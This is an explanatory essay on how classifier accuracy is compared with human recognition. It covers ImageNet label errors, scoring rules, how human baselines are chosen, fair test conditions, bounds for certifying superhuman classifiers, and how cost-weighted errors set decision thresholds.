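# Comparing classifier and human recognition accuracy: fair tests and the errors that matter

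## What an accuracy score measures, and who the human is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a recording of speech, to one of a set of categories. Its accuracy on a test is the share of inputs for which its answer matches the test's answer key. Researchers often give people the same test, or a similar one, and compare the two accuracies. These comparisons are the basis for claims that a classifier recognises objects, spoken words or faces more accurately than people do.

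The claim "the classifier is more accurate than people" doesn't specify which inputs the test used, which answers counted as correct, which people took it, or which errors were counted. Changing any of these can shift the result for the same classifier, and some changes reverse it. Most of the examples below come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, because several research groups have re-examined it photograph by photograph to find out what its scores depend on.

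### The inputs and their labels

Developers train a classifier on a training set of inputs labeled with categories, then measure its accuracy on a test set of different inputs. The commonly used version of ImageNet comes from a 2012 contest and has 1,000 categories. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as over a million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The test labels are not public, so reported ImageNet accuracy is usually accuracy on the validation photographs.

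The reference label is the answer a test counts as correct. Many papers call it the ground truth, which overstates its reliability. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet was labelled. Its creators entered each category name into several search engines and used that name as the proposed label for the photographs that came back. Paid online workers then looked at grids of these photographs and picked out the ones that contained the named object. They did not choose between categories or know what the other 999 were. A label that is close but wrong can easily pass this check. For example, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a school bus labelled "passenger car".

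Estimates of how many labels are wrong differ. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to recheck the validation photographs, and put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%, including the 3.8% of photographs that show no object from any of the 1,000 categories. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, an earlier paper by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, gave an estimate of at least 6% for ImageNet and an average of at least 3.3% across ten common test sets of images, text and audio. Part of the gap comes from differences in judgement. Of the validation photographs, 57% had been checked by more than one earlier correction project, and the projects agreed on fewer than three in five of those, going by the counts that Kisel and colleagues give. The 12% figure is also provisional, because the annotators were not experts on animal species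 and could see classifiers' suggestions while they worked.

A classifier or a person who gives the right answer on a mislabelled photograph loses a point. When both score above 90%, there can easily be more mislabelled photographs than the number separating their scores. Beyer and colleagues took the photographs on which a classifier and the original label disagreed, and used fresh human judgements to decide which was right. In these disagreements, the label was usually right against early classifiers, but by 2020 the best classifiers were right more often than the label. Beyond that point, the original labels are a poor measure of further progress.

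Accuracy also depends on the choice of photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier trained on and those it is later given, and it can occur within a single dataset. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" photographs in ImageNet's training set mostly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while every "canoe" photograph in the validation set shows a kayak. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested classifiers and five trained people under a mild shift. They used the original validation photographs and ImageNetV2, a second set that some of them had collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower on the new photographs, while no person's accuracy changed by more than one point.

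### Three ways to count a correct answer

One photograph that Volkov and colleagues re-examined has the reference label "computer mouse". It also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and several other objects with their own ImageNet categories. Suppose a classifier returns five guesses, most confident first: "desk", "computer keyboard", "computer mouse", "monitor", "printer".

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the first guess matches the single reference label. Here the first guess is "desk", so the answer is wrong.
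- Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of five guesses matches that label. "Computer mouse" is third on the list, so the answer is right.
- Multi-label accuracy is the share for which the first guess matches any valid label. There is a desk in the photograph, so the answer is right.

If the list had begun with "teapot" and still had "computer mouse" third, it would be correct under top-5 accuracy but not under multi-label accuracy.

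The organisers of the ImageNet contest, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, write the top-5 error as

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of photographs and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the reference label and 1 if it does not. The minimum over j means that one match among the five is enough. Top-1 error uses only the first guess.

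Top-5 scoring lets a classifier name the desk and the keyboard without penalty as long as "mouse" is also among its five guesses. It is also lenient on photographs of a single object. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, as Shankar and colleagues point out, so a classifier that lists all five for any turtle will always be marked correct. Across 72 classifiers, they found that multi-label accuracy was a median of 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy. The same classifier's score on the same photographs can therefore vary by about 16 points depending on the scoring rule.

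The choice between top-1 and top-5 accuracy makes little difference when ranking classifiers against one another, since the contest entries came out in the same order under both. It matters more when comparing classifiers with people, because a classifier trained on ImageNet can learn patterns in how the images were labelled. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a perfect observer would match the reference label by choosing at random among the valid ones. For the category "desktop computer", where the images nearly always also show a monitor, keyboard and desk, the figure is 29.9%. Two strong classifiers reached 71.1%. A person can't tell from a photograph that it was found by searching for "desktop computer", and top-1 accuracy counts the classifier's knowledge of this as better recognition.

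When Volkov and colleagues rescored existing systems on the corrected labels, accuracy rose from 91.33% to 91.38% for EVA-02, an image classifier that relies on supervised training, and from 72.5% to 77.6% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that takes both text and images. Some of what had looked like weak recognition in the general model was disagreement with faulty or incomplete labels. Multi-label scores also depend on how thoroughly the annotators searched each photograph. Under the new labels, 33.3% of photographs have more than one valid category, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier projects. The team settled on labelling what a viewer notices at first sight, after a more thorough search turned up socks a few dozen pixels wide.

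Even good multi-label sets need checking by hand. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the errors that remained after the best classifiers had passed 97% on a multi-label subset of ImageNet. It found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, while human reviewers judged another 40% plainly wrong.

### Which errors went into the total

An accuracy score counts different kinds of mistakes together. The difference between them is easiest to see when there are only two categories. In an invented example, a classifier looks for tumours in 1,000 scans, 100 of which show one.

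| | Tumour present (100 scans) | No tumour (900 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a tumour | 90 true positives | 45 false positives |
| Classifier reports no tumour | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

A false positive is a report of something that is absent, and a false negative is a miss. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The base rate is the share of inputs that are positive, here 10%. Accuracy is 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%, which is only 4.5 percentage points higher than a program would score by answering "no tumour" every time.

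A doctor reading the same scans with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would find 80 tumours, clear 882 healthy scans and score 96.2%. The doctor is more accurate than the classifier but misses twice as many tumours. If half of the scans had shown a tumour, the doctor would have scored 89% and the classifier 92.5%. The two are equally accurate at a base rate of about 23%, and the classifier is more accurate above that. Whoever assembles the test chooses the base rate, and so can unintentionally decide which one scores higher.

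The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate. In the table, 90 of the 135 alarms are real, or two in three. If tumours occurred in one scan out of a hundred, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the classifier would raise 90 real alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 scans, so fewer than one in six would be real. Accuracy would hardly change, at just under 95%. Whether the doctor's errors or the classifier's are preferable depends on how harmful a miss and a false alarm each are, a question of decision theory discussed later.

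With 1,000 categories, there is no single positive case. Under top-1 scoring, each error is a false negative for the correct category and a false positive for the category the classifier named instead, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show which categories are affected. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, therefore recommend that studies report patterns of false positives and false negatives alongside accuracy, for both the people and the classifier.

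### Which people

A human baseline is people's score on the test used to judge a classifier, together with who those people were and how the researchers tested them. Researchers often don't report the last two. Cowley and colleagues list well-known comparisons that omit the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them or how much they varied, and note that a 2015 claim to have surpassed people on ImageNet relied on one annotator.

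The contest organisers' own experiment shows how much human accuracy depends on who is tested. Russakovsky and colleagues found that untrained annotators struggled badly with ImageNet, mostly because they did not know that the right category existed. The researchers therefore compared GoogLeNet, the winning classifier of 2014, with two people who had practised.

| Human bar | People's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs |
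|---|---|---|
| Annotator A2, after practice on 100 photographs | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Annotator A1, after practice on 500 photographs | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Either A1 or A2 correct | 2.4% | 4.9% |

GoogLeNet made half as many errors as A2, somewhat more than A1, and twice as many as the pair. But the last row overstates how well two people would do together. It counts a photograph as correct if either annotator labeled it correctly, with no rule for deciding which of them to believe, and it allows the pair up to ten guesses against the program's five. A real panel has to settle on one answer, by vote or discussion, and would do worse. The row also covers only 204 photographs.

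Whether a classifier beats humans can also depend on whether it is compared with the average person or the best one. In the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, the five trained people had multi-label accuracies of 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3% on the original ImageNet photographs. The best classifier had 95.5%, which was above the human mean of 95.2% but below three of the five people. Its margin over the mean was about three photographs in a thousand, too small to support a headline claim that it beats the average trained person. On ImageNetV2, the classifier's accuracy fell to 89.6%, below that of all five people.

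All five labellers were members of the research team. Cowley and colleagues advise against using researchers as participants because they bring their own ideas of how the task should go. But recruiting outsiders was hardly practical here. The labelling took a median of 36 hours, after about two months of training, and the team doubted that outsiders would put in the effort. Three of the five had helped to write the multi-label answers, which could have inflated their scores. The other two had never seen the test photographs, and both scored higher than the best classifier, so familiarity with the photographs does not explain the result.

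Training people to label photographs does not make them experts in what the photographs show. Nine of the ten photographs that all five people got wrong show dogs, and for those a kennel-club judge would set a higher standard than a computer scientist with a labelling guide. In other cases, a crowd of volunteers is a sensible standard. For an experiment on learning new categories from a few examples, Cowley and colleagues averaged the results of 134 online workers on computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before, so expertise would not have helped.

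"Human-level" has no fixed meaning. It may refer to an untrained volunteer, a trained annotator, a professional, the best individual, the average or a panel, and a classifier can outperform one of these and fall well short of another. Recent reporting standards try to make evaluators specify which they mean. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI evaluations, asks which humans served as the reference, under which conditions, and how the evaluators ensured comparability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, and for a justification if the human figure is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's.

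### Three separate questions

Others can check a claim that names its inputs, accepted answers, people and errors, but the comparison may still be unfair, because the two sides may not have done the same task. The people in the 2020 experiment could consult 100 example photographs per category and spend as long as they liked on each answer, while the classifiers had learned from a million photographs or more and gave every test photograph the same amount of computation. Even a perfectly matched test doesn't settle which errors matter, as the doctor and the classifier show. An ordinary test set also doesn't measure whether an answer stays the same after a trivial change to the input, such as a shift of a few pixels. It presents each photograph in only one version, so a classifier can score 95% on it and still change many of its answers when somebody crops the pictures slightly differently.

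## Theory: when two recognition tasks are the same task

A person and a classifier can receive the same photographs and still do different tasks. An ImageNet classifier reads the exact value of every pixel it receives and ranks 1,000 fixed names. A person looks at a screen, for a second or several minutes, and can call the object anything unless given a list. If the two scores differ, one side may be better at recognising objects, or one of these conditions may have lowered the other side's score. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare infants with adults or chimpanzees with children, and much of the theory comes from their work.

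### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a test, while competence is the underlying ability, which the test may not reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to image classifiers in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

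In Firestone's examples from psychology, a fairer test sometimes reveals a competence and sometimes strengthens the evidence that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface. Watching doesn't require good control of the hands, so the puppet show reveals knowledge that the babies' everyday behaviour hides. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never speak English, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

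A classifier can likewise score well without the ability a test is meant to measure, or score badly despite having it. Firestone thinks researchers watch for misleadingly high scores but neglect misleadingly low ones. His examples are mostly convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, which learn from labelled examples to detect small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones.

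### Three ways to make a comparison fair

Firestone first proposes limiting machines in the ways people are limited. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that viewers notice nothing, yet a classifier's answer changes. Some of these alterations are too small to change anything on an ordinary display, so people never received them, though many took the difference in response as a sign that classifiers process images in an alien way. In an experiment Firestone describes, Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for alterations that still misled them. To make these classifiers call a cat a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Some of the original difference had therefore come from the eye, though Firestone doesn't claim that the eye explains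 every error of this type.

An experiment can also restrict people to the labels a classifier can use. Some classifiers confidently label a pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". No person would volunteer that answer, but "abstract pattern" isn't one of the classifier's options. Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and made them choose between the classifier's label and one or more labels drawn at random from ImageNet. People picked the classifier's label more often than chance. But a random label is easy to beat, so someone who prefers "crossword puzzle" to "bagel" wouldn't necessarily pick it out of 1,000 names.

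Firestone recommends giving people and classifiers each a suitable version of the task when equal conditions would distort the result. Ullman and colleagues asked people to recognise objects from ever smaller patches of a photograph. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell suddenly when the patch got any smaller. Classifiers' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that only people rely on indivisible features. But they had chosen the patches through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure with patches selected for the classifier, its accuracy fell just as suddenly. The sudden fall is therefore not unique to people, though people and the classifier probably rely on different parts of the picture, since each needed its own patches.

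One difference between people and machines remained after all three remedies. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Poor human eyesight can't explain the result, because people did better, and neither can different answer options, because people and networks chose between the same two. Firestone concludes that those networks lacked a competence that people have. He also notes that a different architecture overcame the problem, though inefficiently, so the result doesn't extend to machines in general.

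Firestone's standard is looser in another case. When a picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, many classifiers label it "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the category, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that networks could use shape all along, but their earlier training hadn't required it. But the new training changed what the networks computed, whereas the babies at the puppet show needed no new training. The result shows that this type of network can learn to use shape, not that the earlier classifiers already could.

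The case shows how much depends on what "competence" means. Cameron Buckner (2021) warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that people can construe a competence in different ways, so that a disagreement about what deserves credit looks like a disagreement about facts. A classifier's defender can always suggest another condition that held it back. Researchers can test this by naming the condition, removing it and checking whether the classifier's score rises.

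### Conditions to match or report

The table lists the conditions that most often differ. Most of them can favour either side, depending on the test.

| Condition | Favours the classifier when | Favours people when |
|---|---|---|
| Input resolution | it reads pixel values that a screen or the eye blurs | it receives a shrunken copy of the picture |
| Viewing time | people see each picture for a fraction of a second | people can study each picture for minutes |
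| Answer options | people must choose among hundreds of unfamiliar names | only people can answer "none of these" |
| Prior training | its training examples come from the same collection as the test | people know the objects from daily life |
| Examples available while answering | people must remember the examples | only people can look at them again |
| Feedback | it trained with correct answers and people practised without them | people learn from their mistakes in practice and it gets no equivalent |
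| Motivation | people are tired, bored or badly paid | the participants are unusually committed, as researchers may be |
| Scoring | it has five guesses and people have one | several people vote and it answers alone |

In one study of grammar, the apparent difference in ability between people and language models (programs trained to predict text) depended on who had been told what the task was. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues that used sentences with nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. People did better than the models, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples before each test item, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper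 nesting than people had faced.

A test can also miss an ability because of the form of answer it requires. Hu and Frank tested whether language models favour "every child has studied" over "every child have studied". They asked some models directly which sentence was better English, and also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. The direct question requires a model to be sensitive to grammar and also to state a judgement about it.

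The amount of computation a machine can use is comparable to the viewing time a person gets. The image classifiers in Firestone's examples run through a fixed series of steps for each picture. Many newer language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model may fail a problem when its computation is tightly limited but solve it when allowed more. A comparison with a time-limited human baseline therefore needs to state the machine's computation limit, although there is no way to convert seconds into computing steps that makes the two limits equal.

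Scoring is easier to match. Classifiers already produce ranked lists of labels, and Firestone suggests asking people for ranked lists too. Many classifiers label a teapot with the surface of a golf ball as "golf ball". People call it a "teapot", but "golf ball" would probably be high on their lists. Two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might also give different answers, "man" and "marble", without seeing it differently.

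### Matched conditions and working conditions

Firestone's proposals are meant for studying whether a classifier and a person recognise things by similar mechanisms. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a classifier needs a different test.

Suppose a factory might replace an inspector who looks for cracks in glass bottles with a classifier. To find out whether the two use the same visual cues, a researcher could show both the same low-resolution photographs, limit the inspector to a tenth of a second for each, and accept only "cracked" or "sound" as answers. This test would be of little help in choosing between them for the job. At work, the inspector can turn a bottle, hold it up to the light and ask a colleague, but gets tired by the seventh hour, while the classifier's camera gathers dust. The factory needs to know how many cracked bottles each would let through under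 these working conditions. It still has to give both comparable bottles and count their errors by the same rule.

Cowley and colleagues make a similar allowance for fatigue. They advise researchers to avoid tiring participants when fatigue is irrelevant to the question, but to leave it in when the question is whether a machine does better on exhausting work. They also describe a driver looking out for pedestrians, who can read street signs and knows where people tend to cross. A program trained only to detect pedestrians can't use that information, but the driver can get distracted. A test of pure visual search would exclude both the extra information and the distraction, while a test of road safety would have to include them.

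A classifier could thus be more accurate than people on the matched test and less accurate at work, or the reverse, and both results would be correct. It is a mistake to use one result to answer the other question, for example by citing a brief-exposure experiment as a reason to buy a system.

### The charge of human-centred bias

Some philosophers argue that comparisons tend to favour people even when researchers try to be fair. Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. In some research on apes, experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. These conditions were easy to overlook because everybody assumed that they didn't affect the children's performance.

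Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that classifiers need too many training examples. The full ImageNet collection has 14 million images, while a child seems to learn what a new toy is from one encounter. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain then replays and recombines memories during sleep, and Buckner puts the total at tens of thousands of examples. This estimate is rough and probably too high, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical and teach less than the same number of separate photographs. He admits that it is difficult to decide which features of human learning should count, but one example is clearly too low a count. It is also too low for adults who learn a new handwritten character from a single example, since they have spent years reading and writing other characters.

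Millière and Rathkopf divide the bias into two kinds. "Auxiliary oversight" means treating a low score as proof that an ability is missing, without checking whether some side condition caused the score, as in the experiment on nested sentences. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a high score because the system reached it by a method that people don't use. In their example, a program that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a program that looks up memorised sums can't, because it fails on new ones.

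Millière and Rathkopf accept the human case as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that every other system must meet. An obvious objection is that no other yardstick is available, because people are the only undisputed example of these abilities and the systems learned from data people produced. But evidence should be able to settle whether a machine has an ability, and if the definition of that ability includes the human way of exercising it, the answer is no before anyone runs a test.

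For classifiers, the reply is right that human usage has to settle which photographs belong in a category, because "desk" means what people call a desk. A program that sorted photographs perfectly by the camera that took them would still fail to recognize desks. But the reply is wrong about methods, because the category doesn't require a program to find desks the way people do.

### When people wrote the answer key

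People often supply both the reference labels and the score to beat in the same test. The classifier's score is then its agreement with people, which can't by itself show that it is better than they are. Some tasks have an independent source of truth, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour, but many don't.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to compare classifier and human accuracy without knowing the true labels. They assume that every item has a single true label, the oracle label. They use the agreement between observed labels to calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the classifier could have. If the classifier's minimum is above the average annotator's maximum, the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator.

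The annotators' maximum comes from how often they agree. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of items and err independently. They are both right on 81% of items, and must agree on at least those. Conversely, if two equally accurate annotators agree on only 81% of items, neither can be right on more than 90%. For K annotators, the bound is

U = √[ (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) ]

where ℓᵢ is annotator i's label and P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) is the share of items on which annotators i and j agree. The proof assumes that annotators are positively correlated: when one is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with himself or herself, which inflates the bound when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower figure that leaves out these self-comparisons. It is an approximation, and the proof covers it only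 if the annotators are equally accurate.

The classifier's minimum is simply its agreement with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote:

L = P(ℓ_M = ℓ_G)

where ℓ_M is the classifier's label and ℓ_G the combined one. This is ordinary test accuracy. It is a minimum only under a further assumption: on items where the combined label is wrong, the classifier must be at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the annotators' mistake. Its unrewarded correct answers then make up for any points it gains by sharing their errors.

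Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test of 10,000 sentence pairs. Five annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The published bounds imply that two annotators agreed on about 77.3% of pairs. The square root of 0.773 gives the approximate upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, 0.879. Including the self-comparisons, which are a fifth of all the terms, raises average agreement to 0.818 and gives the proven bound, 0.904. SemBERT, a language classifier from 2020, matched the combined label on 91.9% of pairs, which is above the proven bound. If the assumptions hold, SemBERT was therefore more accurate than the average annotator.

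The test set is only a sample, so the measured agreement could be off by chance. The confidence that the classifier is really ahead is at least

S = 1 − exp(−2Ntᵤ²) − exp(−2Ntₗ²)

where N is the number of items, and tᵤ and tₗ are allowances for sampling error in the two bounds, chosen so that together they use up the gap. Xu and colleagues report 0.9999 for SemBERT, but they calculated it from the approximate bound. With the proven bound of 0.904, the same formula gives only about 0.7. On a test with 1,821 sentences, where the task was to tell positive from negative, the best classifier scored 0.971 against a proven bound of 0.960. Even with the approximate bound, its confidence was only 0.62. When the same sentences had five grades of sentiment, the best classifier scored 0.591, below both bounds. That doesn't show that it was worse than people, because its true accuracy may be above its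 minimum and theirs below their maximum.

The assumption about the classifier's errors is the weak point. Xu and colleagues checked it on an artificial task with known answers, in which ten annotators named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 generated images. The assumption held for every classifier they tried, but they had trained those classifiers on other generated images, so the classifiers had never seen the annotators' mistakes. A classifier trained on people's labels can learn their habits, as ImageNet classifiers learned which object in a photo of a cluttered desk the label was likely to name. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, report a similar problem with sentence pairs. On several such datasets, classifiers did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the workers who wrote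 the second sentences had used words such as "not" in predictable ways. If SemBERT relied on such cues, it could have repeated annotators' errors more often than the proof allows. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trustworthy labels to check the assumptions.

Under this method, "superhuman" also means only that the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator. The method can't show that the classifier beats the annotators' majority vote, because it uses that vote as the answer key. It also assumes that each item has one true label. When a sentence has two reasonable readings, disagreement lowers the bound on the annotators' accuracy even though neither reading is a mistake.

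### "Superhuman" scores and published checklists

Declerck and colleagues examined how test makers obtained the human scores that systems were said to beat on language tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks, the best systems of the time were ahead on six. The systems answered every test question, but on most tasks people answered only a sample, sometimes of just 100 questions. Declerck and colleagues call this the most glaring problem. A random sample gives an unbiased but imprecise score. On a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, with a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

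Other faults were more likely to count against people. One reading task paid about $3.60 an hour. Another asked people to mark each answer true or false. Their error rate was 18.2%, and their pay is unknown. Some of the reference labels were plainly wrong. In one example, the passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with it, and the answer key has "true". A system may reach such an answer through regularities in the data that a careful reader can't pick up. On SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers, so disagreements between people lowered it. The researchers conclude that there was no real evidence that systems had superhuman language ability or that people were still better.

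They ask test makers to document who the annotators were, what they earned, what training and guidelines they received, and how their answers were combined into one score. They also want every individual answer published, so that others can calculate the best, worst and average human scores. They want a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman, which is more debatable because accuracy and explanation are separate abilities, and Buckner argues that people have poor insight into their own decisions.

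Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to first list the abilities that only one side would bring to the task, then give both sides the same or equivalent trials. Finally, they advise running the human part as a proper psychology experiment, with a pilot study, a random order of trials, checks for inattention and a measure of how much participants vary. In their own experiment on learning new categories, they labelled the categories with letters instead of names so that language wouldn't help, and showed blurred reminders of the examples so that the task wouldn't become a memory test. They acknowledge that participants may have matched the new object directly to the reminders. Online participants see small or blurry images on whatever display they own, so Cowley and colleagues suggest asking about equipment or setting a minimum standard for it.

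More recent checklists cover what developers publish about large general-purpose models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they recruited human participants, how they elicited the participants' performance, and how the human test differed from the machine's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Citing a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, it notes that developers often claim scores "above human average" without specifying how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable gaps. It singled out the conditions under which developers tested their models as a weak area across the industry.

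A comparison can be unfair even when the human baseline is well documented. Cowley and colleagues point out that their framework deals only with bias for or against the human participants, and that the machine's side needs the same scrutiny. A developer could follow every recommendation about recruitment and pay and still test the classifier on badly cropped pictures.

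## Theory: how to weigh one error against another

When one reader misses more cases and another raises more false alarms, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Comparing them by accuracy implicitly treats one false alarm as being as bad as one miss, because every error lowers the score by the same amount.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give two cases where equal weights are hard to defend. In criminal sentencing, equal weights would make a wrongful imprisonment exactly as bad as a wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a miss can lead to death, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Accuracy weights both errors equally, but it is still popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024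 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure for two-category classifiers at the two conferences that weren't about health.

### Counting the cost

The alternative is to count each kind of error separately and multiply by what it costs:

total cost = (FP × C_FP) + (FN × C_FN)

The total cost of a reader's errors is C_FP × FP + C_FN × FN, where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and C_FP and C_FN are the costs of one of each. Dividing the total by the number of cases gives the expected cost per case. The costs needn't be money; Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. The most accurate reader is guaranteed to have the lowest total cost only if C_FP and C_FN are equal, because the total is then proportional to the number of errors.

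Take an invented screening programme for 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.95) | 15 | 495 | 94.9% |
| Classifier (sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.99) | 40 | 99 | 98.6% |
| Always answering "healthy" | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

Calling everyone healthy gives the highest accuracy. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as M, the human reader's errors total 15M + 495 and the classifier's total 40M + 99. The human's total is lower when 25M is greater than 396, so the human is better than the classifier if a miss counts as more than about 15.8 false alarms. Calling everyone healthy gives a total of 100M, which is the lowest only if a miss counts as less than 1.65 false alarms. Between 1.65 and 15.8, the classifier is best. If a miss counts as more than 627 false alarms, treating all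 10,000 people as ill is better than using either reader.

The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had the disease, the human would miss 150 cases and raise 450 false alarms, while the classifier would miss 400 and raise 90. The human would then be the better choice if a miss were more than 1.44 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital clinic that sees patients with symptoms could therefore be right to choose the human while a national screening programme is right to choose the classifier, even if both consider a miss equally bad.

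### From costs to a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score for each case, and with suitable training the score can serve as an estimate of the probability p that the case is positive. The costs then determine how high p must be before it is worth acting, for example by ordering a biopsy. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

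(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, or p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Elkan points out that standard learning methods use this threshold implicitly, because they are designed to maximise accuracy. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Anyone who sets a threshold is therefore also choosing, knowingly or not, how bad one error is relative to the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 5% is acting as if an untreated disease were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

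The right threshold can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, even though the payment is almost certainly honest. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40%.

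The rule depends on accurate probabilities. A classifier trained on a collection in which half the cases are positive will give scores that are far too high for a population where 1% are. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the scores when only the base rate has changed. Suppose a patient scores 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. Moving from a base rate of 50% to one of 1% divides the odds by 99, which leaves 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.3%. At a threshold of 5%, the patient still needs a follow-up, but at 10% the uncorrected score would have led to a needless one.

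### ROC curves and operating points

Each threshold gives a classifier one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these pairs. Its vertical axis is sensitivity and its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. A classifier that guesses at random follows the diagonal between them.

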